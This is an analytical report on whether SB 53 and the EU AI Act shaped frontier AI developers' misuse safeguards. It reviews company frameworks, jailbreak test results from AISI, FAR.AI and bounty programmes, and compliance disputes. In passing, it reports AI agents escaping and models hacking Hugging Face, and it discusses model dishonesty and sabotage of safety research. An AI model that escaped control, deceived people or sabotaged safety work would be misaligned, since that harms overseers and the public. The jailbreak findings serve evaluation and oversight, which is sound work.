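Neither company named an AI safety law when it explained its first strong protections against biological misuse. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons for activating them before the company knew whether Claude Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), required them, and it expected to need practice in refining them.

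The form of the safeguards supports this explanation. Anthropic's report matches each measure to a criterion in the RSP, such as monitoring or fixing jailbreaks quickly. The first classifiers covered only biological weapons, whereas the draft Code also covered cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. A company that was mainly preparing for the Code would probably have spread its effort across more of these risks.

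OpenAI gave a similar explanation. Its framework has a "High" level for models that could give meaningful help to novices trying to create biological or chemical threats. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that the company expected future models to reach that level and thought it unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs". OpenAI had already put early versions of the safeguards on o3, which was below the High level, and used what it learned to improve its human review. When it released ChatGPT agent, it said that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

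OpenAI's own policy would have made it hard to release ChatGPT agent as a "High" model without safeguards. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, this was the first time OpenAI had argued that a system was safe because of its safeguards, and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. OpenAI could have put off making that argument by deciding that the model was still below the "High" threshold. Its choice not to do so is some evidence of real caution, although a company that expected questions from regulators might have done the same.

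These documents don't mention the law, but that is only weak evidence that the law played no part. Developers write safety reports to explain why a model needs protection, so they have little reason to discuss their legal department's advice in them.

### What a member of Anthropic's staff says

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the RSP. His account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is more revealing. He writes that Anthropic's models would not resist jailbreaks as well as they do without "something very much like the RSP", and that researchers prioritized the constitutional classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them to make the models robust.

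He describes the problem as one of coordination. A classifier that works in the laboratory still has to be built into the company's products and run cheaply. Someone has to deal with customers whose harmless questions it blocks and decide who gets an exemption. Other companies that sell access to Anthropic's models have to run the same classifiers. These jobs belong to different departments with other priorities, and if some neglect the work, the model is easy to jailbreak. The RSP gave all these departments a common goal and put a senior official in charge of it.

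The public report on the ASL-3 protections helped too. Karnofsky says that when staff proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. This is useful evidence about how SB 53 could work, because the law also requires large developers to publish what they do and justify material changes. But the report was voluntary, and the company that published it has many employees who care about safety. Karnofsky thinks the effect of such policies depends mostly on having people who take them seriously.

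Karnofsky helped invent the RSP and works for the company, so he has reason to think well of it. His account is more credible because parts of it are less flattering. He is unsure whether jailbreak resistance was worth the effort, and he says the RSP had mixed effects on security against theft.

In his account, the prospect of regulation also played a part. One original goal of the policies was to try out practices that governments could later require, and he notes that companies introduced them when the prospects for aggressive regulation were "roughly at their peak". Prominent scientists had just warned of catastrophic risks, and the British government was about to hold its first AI safety summit. The first RSP came before any of the laws, so the order of events alone would not have revealed this influence. But wanting to shape a future law is a different motive from fearing a penalty.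 A company can build a safeguard to show legislators that it is practical, even if it expects no fine for leaving it out.

### What the companies' lobbying reveals

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the legislature passed it. In *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, Anthropic says the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. It warns that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models might have more reason to cut back their safety programmes to compete.

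If the first statement is true, SB 53 cannot have caused Anthropic's main safety practices, though it could still stop the company from dropping them. Anthropic would also have reason to endorse the law if it wanted to impose on its rivals costs that it already bore. The endorsement could still be sincere, but the claim about preserving safety programmes is a prediction from an interested party, and the best way to test it is to see whether any developer has cut back since the law took effect.

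OpenAI's lobbying is harder to interpret. The company opposed SB 53, which suggests it expected the law to be a burden, but the burden could have been paperwork or an unwelcome precedent. It later asked for a stricter law, after the Hugging Face hack. Constantin reports that it was also rewriting its own safety rules because its agents had escaped. The incident explains these actions better than state or EU law does, although the investigations that followed may have added to the pressure.

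### xAI's frameworks and the legal calendar

xAI offers the best evidence that law changed what a developer wrote. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), published in February of that year, listed refusal training, input and output filters and other safeguards that it "may potentially utilize". It left important thresholds for a later version. For a test of practical virology knowledge, the draft gave the threshold as "X%", with 15% as an example.

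On 31 July, two days before the EU's rules applied, xAI said it would sign the Code's safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Less than three weeks later, xAI (2025) published its finished *Risk Management Framework*. By 19 September, the company was also using input filters as a misuse safeguard, along with a fixed set of safety instructions, when outside developers ran Grok 4 Fast through its interface, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025).

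The later changes follow the law even more closely. Just before the new year, xAI (2025) published its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which says it complies with SB 53. The following April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported tests under that framework for harmful manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Manipulation is one of the four risks the Code requires signatories to assess, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it. In its June revision, xAI (2026) used terms from the Code's safety chapter and said so in a footnote.

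Companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks, and xAI was releasing more capable models, which could also explain the earlier steps. The February draft already listed input filters, so xAI was considering them before it signed anything. One can be fairly confident that SB 53 and the Code influenced the timing and contents of xAI's later frameworks, but much less confident that they caused the filters.

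The influence may not have improved safety much. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the August framework reduced risk very little. Its strongest example concerns dishonest models rather than misuse. xAI proposed a measurable but lenient threshold for releasing a model: it had to be dishonest in less than half of the cases on a test that, according to the critique, has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

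### Signatories, Meta and Chinese developers

Meta refused to sign the Code but still wrote a safety framework, so a company did not have to sign to produce one. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers against the Code's commitments lists version 1.1 of Meta's framework as dated 14 July 2025, four days after the Code came out. The comparison also lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

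The AI Act binds Meta as well as the signatories, so Meta's framework does not show that the law was irrelevant. Comparing Meta with the signatories can at most show what signing adds, and even that is uncertain because Meta had published the weights of its main models and the signatories mostly had not. If Meta relied less on classifiers, its decision to publish weights could be the reason.

The Seoul pledge is another possible cause. METR counts sixteen companies that agreed to publish frameworks in May 2024 and four that joined later. By December 2025, only twelve companies had published one, so the pledge was not enough for at least eight of the twenty. The twelve include Naver and G42, whose main businesses are outside both the EU and California, so the pledge may have been enough for some companies.

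Chinese developers come closest to being a comparison group that Western law does not cover. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Code. DeepSeek's models were below SB 53's threshold in 2025, and they were much easier to jailbreak than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. One would expect this pattern if Western law made a difference.

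But the gap has several other explanations. The Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their models, which makes classifiers less useful to them, and they answer to a government with different priorities. They may also face less pressure from business customers who ask about weapons risks. Publishing weights can't fully explain the missing frameworks, because Meta published both weights and a framework. It could still explain much of the difference in safeguards, and nobody has separated its effect from the law's. The AI Act may also apply to Chinese models offered in the EU, so these companies are not a clean comparison group.

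Comparing the same company's safeguards over time may be more useful. If the AI Office starts fining developers for weak safeguards and a Chinese company then adds filters to its European service but not its domestic one, the difference will be hard to explain without the law.

### Promises weakened while the law stood

If the law keeps safeguards in place, developers should find it hard to weaken them once the law applies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) provides a test of this, because the company has revised it eight times.

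Some of the early revisions to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy loosened it before the EU's model rules applied. In October 2024, Anthropic allowed six months between full evaluations instead of three and made the ASL-3 requirements less specific. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand. Anthropic explained in its changelog that large numbers of people are more likely to misuse a model through a universal jailbreak than through an employee's theft of its weights. That is a reasonable argument for spending on jailbreak resistance first, but the timing attracted criticism, including a post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

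The largest change came on 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the RSP as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the protections were not ready, and version 3.0 dropped it. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the more demanding protections against well-resourced attackers are among the recommendations.

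Two months earlier, when Anthropic announced its compliance document for SB 53, it had said that the law ensured such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic published a long explanation of why it abandoned its pledge, but the law does not seem to have made the change any harder. The company had put its legal duties in the compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy, so it could rewrite the RSP without necessarily changing the document it relies on to satisfy California.

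This separation also meant that, for some risks, Anthropic now promises more in the document it wrote for the law than in its voluntary policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the new policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or mentions cyber operations, which the old one had treated only as a capability to watch. The compliance framework covers all three. Anthropic also doubled its cyber safeguards team before releasing Fable 5, months after dropping the word "cyber" from its main policy, so the text of a voluntary framework is a poor guide to what a developer is building.

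Anthropic blamed weak regulation for the change. It cited an anti-regulatory political climate, uncertainty over whether models had crossed its thresholds, and future requirements that no company could meet alone. It also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Together with Karnofsky's remark about 2023, Anthropic's account suggests a simple explanation, that the company promised more when it expected strict laws and less when it stopped expecting them.

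Karnofsky rejects part of that account. He says that the revision was mainly a response to design flaws, that he began pushing for it in February 2025, and that the poor outlook for regulation was already well known when the revision came out. One of those flaws is relevant to any law that enforces a company's own promises. Because reaching a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause or adopt very expensive protections, the company had a reason to conclude that its models had not reached it. SB 53 could give developers the same incentive, since a developer that admits its model is dangerous may then have to follow the costly part of its framework.

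Neither account involves weaker misuse safeguards. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had weakened its commitment to stronger protections later but had not lowered any existing ones. The latest RSP promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". That promise is real but easy to keep, because the company has improved its classifiers a good deal since then.

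Anthropic's decision to keep its biology classifiers is more informative than the promise. When it activated them, the company said in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it might remove or adjust them if Claude Opus 4 did not need them. More than nine months later, it still had them in place, although by Karnofsky's account it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a large controlled trial. The EU's rules and SB 53 both applied by then, but so did Anthropic's RSP, and its later models were more capable, so any of these could have contributed to the decision.

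### A worked attribution for Anthropic's biology classifiers

Anthropic put its biology classifiers into use in May 2025. The EU AI Act could have caused that decision, since the EU had already adopted it, but SB 53 is not a plausible cause because California's governor did not sign it until September. Before reading anything Anthropic wrote about its motives, someone assessing the case might give a 20% chance that Anthropic would not have deployed the classifiers then without the AI Act.

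Anthropic's report on the protections does not mention the Act. The chance of that omission might be 70% if the Act had been decisive and 95% if it had not. A starting probability of 20% that the Act was decisive is equivalent to odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 0.70/0.95 lowers them to about 0.18, or a probability of 16%, so the omission hardly changes the estimate.

Karnofsky's account counts for more, because he explains in detail how the RSP led to the work. Suppose there was a 25% chance that he would write such an account without crediting the Act if the Act had been decisive, and a 75% chance if it had not. The odds that the Act was decisive then fall by a further two-thirds, to about 0.06, or a probability of 6%. A judge who started at 40% would end at 14%.

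All these inputs are guesses, and the calculation treats the two documents as independent although both come from people at Anthropic. The judge could reasonably put the chance that the classifiers depended on the AI Act at roughly one in ten. The judge could be about 80% confident that they depended on the RSP or something like it, given Karnofsky's account and the match between the safeguards and the policy's criteria. It is also more likely than not that the prospect of regulation in 2023 encouraged Anthropic to write the RSP. But the policy had other purposes, so expected laws can't be credited with everything that followed from it.

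The law is probably not what keeps the classifiers in place now, although Anthropic would find it harder to remove them than it did in 2025. It would probably have to amend its compliance framework and publish a justification, and the AI Office could ask how the weaker system satisfied the Code. But Anthropic chose the classifiers before either law applied and has since promised to maintain them, so there is perhaps a one in ten chance that it would have dropped them by now without the laws. Budgets, board minutes and emails with the company's lawyers could change that estimate considerably, but outsiders are unlikely to see them unless a court or regulator obtains them.

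## What attack tests show about current safeguards

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its experts took minutes to break some safeguards and many hours to break others, depending on what the attacker wanted, which company ran the system and whether the company had published the model's weights.

### Biological and chemical misuse

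AISI tests safeguards in partnership with developers. Its experts pose as malicious users and look for one jailbreak that reliably gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. They tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on biological misuse, one of the subjects that developers defend most heavily. They broke one system in 10 minutes and the other in 7 hours. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

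Two systems are too few to establish a trend. AISI did not name them, so the difference could just as easily reflect different developers as change over time. AISI also cautions that the comparison measured whether the models would answer, not whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

Paid outsiders spent 1,700 hours in total attacking Anthropic's improved classifiers, while AISI's 7 hours is the time until an attack succeeded, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The closest equivalent to AISI's figure is the 30 hours before one attack got answers to most of the test questions, though this comparison is still rough because the attackers and the definitions of success were different.

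These safeguards matter more as models improve. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic released the model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

The model's own refusals did not improve along with its abilities. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Those requests covered many subjects besides weapons, but the result suggests Anthropic relies heavily on the classifiers around the model.

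### Cyber misuse

Safeguards have generally been weaker outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI needed about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI says such gaps arise because developers build some classifiers to cover a single subject, and because subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to block without annoying customers.

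Cyber misuse is hard to block because legitimate security work often involves the same actions as an attack. Companies hire security professionals to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and Anthropic points out that only the context, such as who authorised the work, separates this from a crime. Anthropic's Fable 5 model blocks many of these activities for everyone until the company has better ways to limit them to trusted users. At launch, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Fable 5's safeguards, which also cover other subjects, triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

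Anthropic and outside testers attacked these cyber safeguards in several ways before or around the launch. SC Media, a security news site, summarises the results from the model's system card:

| Attackers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a public bounty programme | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks that each worked for a specific task |
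| Participants in a private bounty programme | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, which tried to create ransomware using the older Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | 20 hours | No success |

The public bounty averaged one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts must have been automated or very short. Anthropic says the two successful jailbreaks involved simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses.

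Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours puts only a loose limit on how often a safeguard fails. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−rT). For T = 1,000, that chance is 5% when r is about 0.003, or one jailbreak every 333 hours. The bounty is therefore good evidence that the participants would need more than 333 hours on average to find one, but ten people working full time would reach that total in less than a week. More skilled attackers might need much less time.

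Amazon researchers found a bypass within three days of Fable 5's launch, and their report led to the model's suspension. This is consistent with the bounty results, because the bounty was for universal jailbreaks and Anthropic considers this bypass minor. A developer can therefore truthfully report that testers found no universal jailbreak, and a government can soon afterward decide that a lesser one justifies withdrawing the model.

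People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after launch, and Anthropic's reply that the result was not a real jailbreak. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity", which leaves open whether anyone has found less severe ones.

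### Four developers under the same attacks

Developers have usually compared a new model's safeguards with those of their previous model. The research nonprofit FAR.AI instead ran the same attacks on models from four companies and published the results on 29 July 2026 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Its software automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts in total. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker using the same software would spend to find one.

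| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for an attack that worked in every domain; $24 for cyber alone |

FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for Gemini and Grok, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as well as cyberattacks. Some used components that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI says that defences against every weakness it found already exist and that other developers use them.

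The test design favours developers that have prepared for known techniques. FAR.AI's estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI says that involving an expert increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. It also warns that finding no universal jailbreak does not certify a model as secure. Under the Code, developers should expect people trying to steal a model's weights to have a budget of €1 million. Even if $14,000 were the true cost of breaking Fable 5, it would be less than 2% of that budget.

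The threshold for success affects the results too. An attack that got detailed answers to six of eight questions would be universal under the looser definition that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which requires only a majority, but not under FAR.AI's, which requires more than three quarters. The gap between Grok and Fable 5 is too large for such details to explain, but they could easily change which of two models with similar safeguards ranks higher.

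A low price also does not show how dangerous the answers are, because FAR.AI measured only how hard it was to get harmful answers and not how much they would help someone build a weapon. A developer might reasonably put lighter safeguards on a model that knows less about weapons, and the Code allows this.

### Models with published weights

Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than hosted models, which run on the developer's own servers. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and the developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies already downloaded. But hosting alone does not make a model secure. AISI found that hosted models from companies with weaker safeguards took about as long to break as open-weight models.

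Ordinary security rankings can hide the difference between hosted and open-weight models. The security company F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 a score of 93.2 in August, between Fable 5 at 98.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano at 91.7. These scores concern general security, not weapons. A high score for an open-weight model also gives little assurance if an attacker can retrain the model before using it.

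Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. On 26 October 2026, AISI reported on this method for open-weight models that work with proteins. The filtering was effective and removed mainly the abilities it targeted, but AISI concluded that the protection would not necessarily survive further training. Someone with the right data might be able to teach the model what the developer left out.

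Open-weight models also limit how long a hosted model's safeguards can keep a dangerous ability out of reach. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as leading hosted models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the gap stays near 4 to 7 months, even a perfect cyber classifier on a hosted model will delay attackers by only about half a year. Defenders can still use that time to fix the software flaws the model can find.

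### Legal pressure and other explanations

The AI Act and SB 53 apply to all four companies that FAR.AI tested, and all four have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Yet the cost of breaking their models differed more than a hundredfold, so the laws' requirements alone cannot explain which companies have strong safeguards.

Money does not explain the differences between companies' safeguards either. Google's turnover is far larger than Anthropic's, so it can afford more safeguards and faces a higher maximum fine, but Gemini was much easier to break than Claude. The remaining explanations include skill, conviction, customer demands and how likely each company thinks a penalty is. AISI attributes the differences to how much effort companies make and which systems they choose to protect best, but its tests cannot show the reasons for that effort or those choices.

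FAR.AI published its results four days before the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. A company might have accepted a weak safeguard in July because the AI Office could not yet fine it, then started improving the safeguard in August. The results are therefore more useful as a baseline for measuring the effect of enforcement than as evidence that enforcement doesn't work.

A simpler explanation than regulation for why safeguards are stronger against biological misuse than against cyberattacks is that few people need detailed help with pathogens. Anthropic's early decision to build classifiers for biological weapons first would have widened the gap. The gap matches the coverage of SB 53, which includes biological weapons fully but cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. However, AISI observed it in models released by October 2025, before SB 53 took effect.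 The EU Code covers both subjects, so it wouldn't explain the difference.

The timing of Anthropic's cyber safeguards does not match the timing of legal events either. The June order on Fable 5 is the strongest government action over a jailbreak so far, but Anthropic had doubled its cyber safeguards team before Fable 5 launched, and the bounty results came from the same preparations. Only the later classifier was a direct response to the order.

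No published result seems to separate legal pressure from these other causes. Researchers could rerun FAR.AI's attacks on the next Gemini and Grok models, but any improvement might come from embarrassment over the July results. A better test would compare how one company's safeguards handle requests just inside and just outside a legal definition. For example, the Code includes large-scale cyberattacks, but not ordinary fraud, among the risks that every signatory must assess. If the safeguards were much weaker against fraud requests than against cyberattack requests, and the company's own policy treated both as equally serious, the law would be a likely cause.

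### Which figures a regulator could check

A regulator can confirm that a jailbreak works by trying it, but failed attempts cannot prove that a safeguard has no jailbreaks. If testers report finding none, the regulator can check only how hard they looked and how they judged their results.

| Published result | What a regulator would need | How far it could check today |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's costs for Gemini and Grok | Access to the same versions of the models, and FAR.AI's attacks | Largely, if the versions are still available; FAR.AI has kept some attacks private |
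| AISI's hours to a jailbreak | The names of the systems and AISI's test records | Only with AISI's help |
| No universal jailbreak in Fable 5's public bounty | Logs of the attempts and the rules for judging them | The AI Office can demand these; the public has to trust Anthropic |
| No critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's severity criteria and every jailbreak it knows of | Partly; much depends on Anthropic's own judgment |
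| Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions | Usage records from the launch period | The AI Office can demand these, if Anthropic has kept them |

The AI Office could run its own attacks on the model instead of relying on the developer's account, if it can spare the staff. California's attorney general can subpoena test records, though SB 53 does not create a state testing programme.

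Most published results still come from the developers. Anthropic says in its system card for Fable 5.1 that it ran most of the evaluations itself. It also uses outside evaluators under the compliance framework it wrote for SB 53 and the EU Code, and their findings contribute to its decisions about launching models. This links the law to safeguard testing more directly than its earlier explanations of its biology classifiers did, although the company used outside testers before either law applied.

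The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is redacted. Some secrecy is sensible, because a full account of a successful attack would help the next attacker, but it stops independent researchers from checking the company's conclusions. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares that system card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google, to assess how transparent and verifiable they were. The researchers did not test the models, so their analysis cannot show how strong the safeguards are.

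### How quickly the figures go out of date

Anthropic changed Fable or its safeguards four times in the five months after the model's launch on 9 June 2026. It added a cyber classifier when the model returned on 1 July. In early August, it cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

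The August change came within nine days of FAR.AI's results. Anthropic made the change to reduce wrongful refusals, and Fable 5 still blocked sensitive work in virology and toxicology, so it may not have helped attackers. But FAR.AI's result for biology no longer described the system customers were using, and nobody seems to have published a test comparing the two versions. When Anthropic later said that Fable 5.1 had the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, readers needed to know whether Anthropic meant the launch version or the looser one.

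A developer can also change what counts as a jailbreak. In June, the Amazon technique got Fable 5 to produce a list of software vulnerabilities, among other outputs. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, so an attacker no longer needs a jailbreak to get such a list. The number of successful jailbreaks could fall after such a change even if the classifiers had not improved.

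Attackers' methods improve too. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, the time an expert needed to break a safeguard without it is a much weaker measure of the safeguard's strength.

Falling prices could have a similar effect on estimates in dollars. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models cost $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 at launch. If queries were the only cost of an attack and an attacker needed the same number of them, a search that cost $14,000 on Fable 5 would cost $11,200 on Fable 5.2, even if the safeguards were equally strong.

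A regulator therefore needs to know exactly which version the testers attacked, when they attacked it, and what methods they had available. Even for a developer's most capable models, the Code normally allows six months between updates to the Model Report, so the AI Office could be reading about a safeguard that went out of use months earlier.

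## Telling documented process from resistance to attack

Most of what outsiders know about a safeguard comes from documents that its developer wrote. A documented process is a set of written policies, assessments and reports showing that a developer took certain steps. It can accompany a strong safeguard or a weak one. The laws on frontier AI mostly require documents, so a developer may find it cheaper to comply by improving its paperwork than by making its model harder to jailbreak.

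### How compliance can reward paperwork

Developers write much of the standard that officials hold them to, and they are usually the first to decide whether they have met it. Gallagher describes two examples in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project. A week after publishing its 50% limit on dishonest answers, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026, Google updated a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google has promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance, but a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations covered the update, and later that Google had run additional ones. A developer could interpret a promise about jailbreaks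 just as freely, though neither dispute was about jailbreaks.

Documents are also much easier to inspect than resistance to attack. An official can find a missing section in an afternoon, whereas finding a jailbreak may take a skilled team weeks. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the likely result in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When someone has two tasks and only one is easy to measure, strong rewards for the measurable one draw effort away from the other.

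Suppose a safety team has ten spare weeks before a release. Each week of paperwork closes a gap that a regulator has a 50% chance of finding and would punish with a €10 million fine, so it saves €5 million on average. Each week of attack testing removes a jailbreak that the regulator has a 2% chance of finding and would punish with a €100 million fine, so it saves €2 million on average. The team will do paperwork, even though the fine for the jailbreak is ten times as large. The regulator would have to find 5% of such jailbreaks to make testing equally worthwhile. Once the team has closed every gap in its documents, another week of paperwork saves nothing.

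SB 53's ban on misleading statements pushes in the same direction, since a vague promise is harder to contradict than a number.

Attack testing also carries a legal risk, because finding a weakness creates evidence that the developer knew of it. On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, state attorneys general (2026) asked the company to preserve all documents that might be relevant to their review. That letter may make engineers reluctant to record jailbreaks they cannot fix. In a recital of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories to the Code recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". But the recital covers incidents, not jailbreaks found in testing, and an American jury would not have to follow it. The US Environmental Protection Agency goes further with a policy, adopted in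 1995, that waives or reduces part of the penalty for companies that find, report and promptly fix their own violations.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, rates models as "High" or "Critical" in several areas of risk and requires safeguards at each level. It led to a legal dispute soon after SB 53 took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that in February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not applied them.

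OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It also said it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. If a court thought OpenAI's reading was reasonable, the careless drafting would have helped the company.

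On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with the new laws. It serves as the framework that SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. The table compares it with the older framework.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, according to OpenAI | To manage the most serious risks, sometimes beyond what the law requires | To meet "baseline legal requirements" |
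| Misuse risks | Biological and chemical; cyber | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation |
| Response to a model at the top cyber level | Stronger safeguards during development and before release | "Appropriate" mitigations, with none assigned to a particular level |
| Role under SB 53 | Supporting document | The framework that OpenAI must follow |

Since May, SB 53 has required OpenAI to follow the new document instead of the old one, whose more specific commitments probably no longer bind the company. OpenAI still must not mislead the public about those commitments. It had an ordinary reason to separate the documents, because they define catastrophic risk differently and only the new one depends on legal computing thresholds. Even so, a dispute like the one in February would now be harder to bring under the duty to follow the framework.

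The new framework gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. The company uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and "may" ask outside experts to test its safeguards. It defines three tiers each for cyber, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. The published document also omits the outline of safeguards for each tier that the Code requires. The full version for the AI Office might include it, but in California the published text is the framework.

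### Would the missing tiers have stopped a jailbreak?

In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published a risk tier in any category for the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach.

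OpenAI can fairly argue that it never promised to publish the tiers. The new framework commits it to reviewing them when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, which it could have done internally. The Midas Project could answer that SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, and that a summary without the tiers leaves out the main result. California does not seem to have taken a public position. If the state counted one violation per release, it could collect at most $3 million.

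For misuse, the missing tiers would have told readers almost nothing new. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model as Critical for cyber, and the definition of Critical nearly matches that of Tier 3 in the new framework word for word. The card also treats Astra as High for biology, a level that closely resembles Tier 2. Anyone with both documents can easily work out the two tiers. The omission matters more for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category. OpenAI published many tests of Astra's alignment but did not turn them into a tier.

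Publishing the tiers would not have made Astra harder to jailbreak either. Forlini reports that OpenAI committed to different mitigations for each tier, but the framework does not assign any, so a different tier would not have required a different safeguard. OpenAI could fix the alleged breach by adding a short table to each system card. A developer that published every tier and released a model with a known universal jailbreak might still comply with its framework. The February allegation was more serious because it concerned missing safeguards, though those safeguards were meant to control the model's own behaviour rather than its users.

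### Separate compliance documents elsewhere

Anthropic's separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, came out five months before OpenAI's. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. Gallagher also says it was designed to be easy to pass, and so expects an auditor would find that Anthropic had followed it. This criticism is somewhat one-sided, since the framework covers some risks that the voluntary policy leaves out.

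xAI has a single framework, but that did not prevent disputes. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports another Midas Project argument, that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, may have broken California law by not publishing transparency reports.

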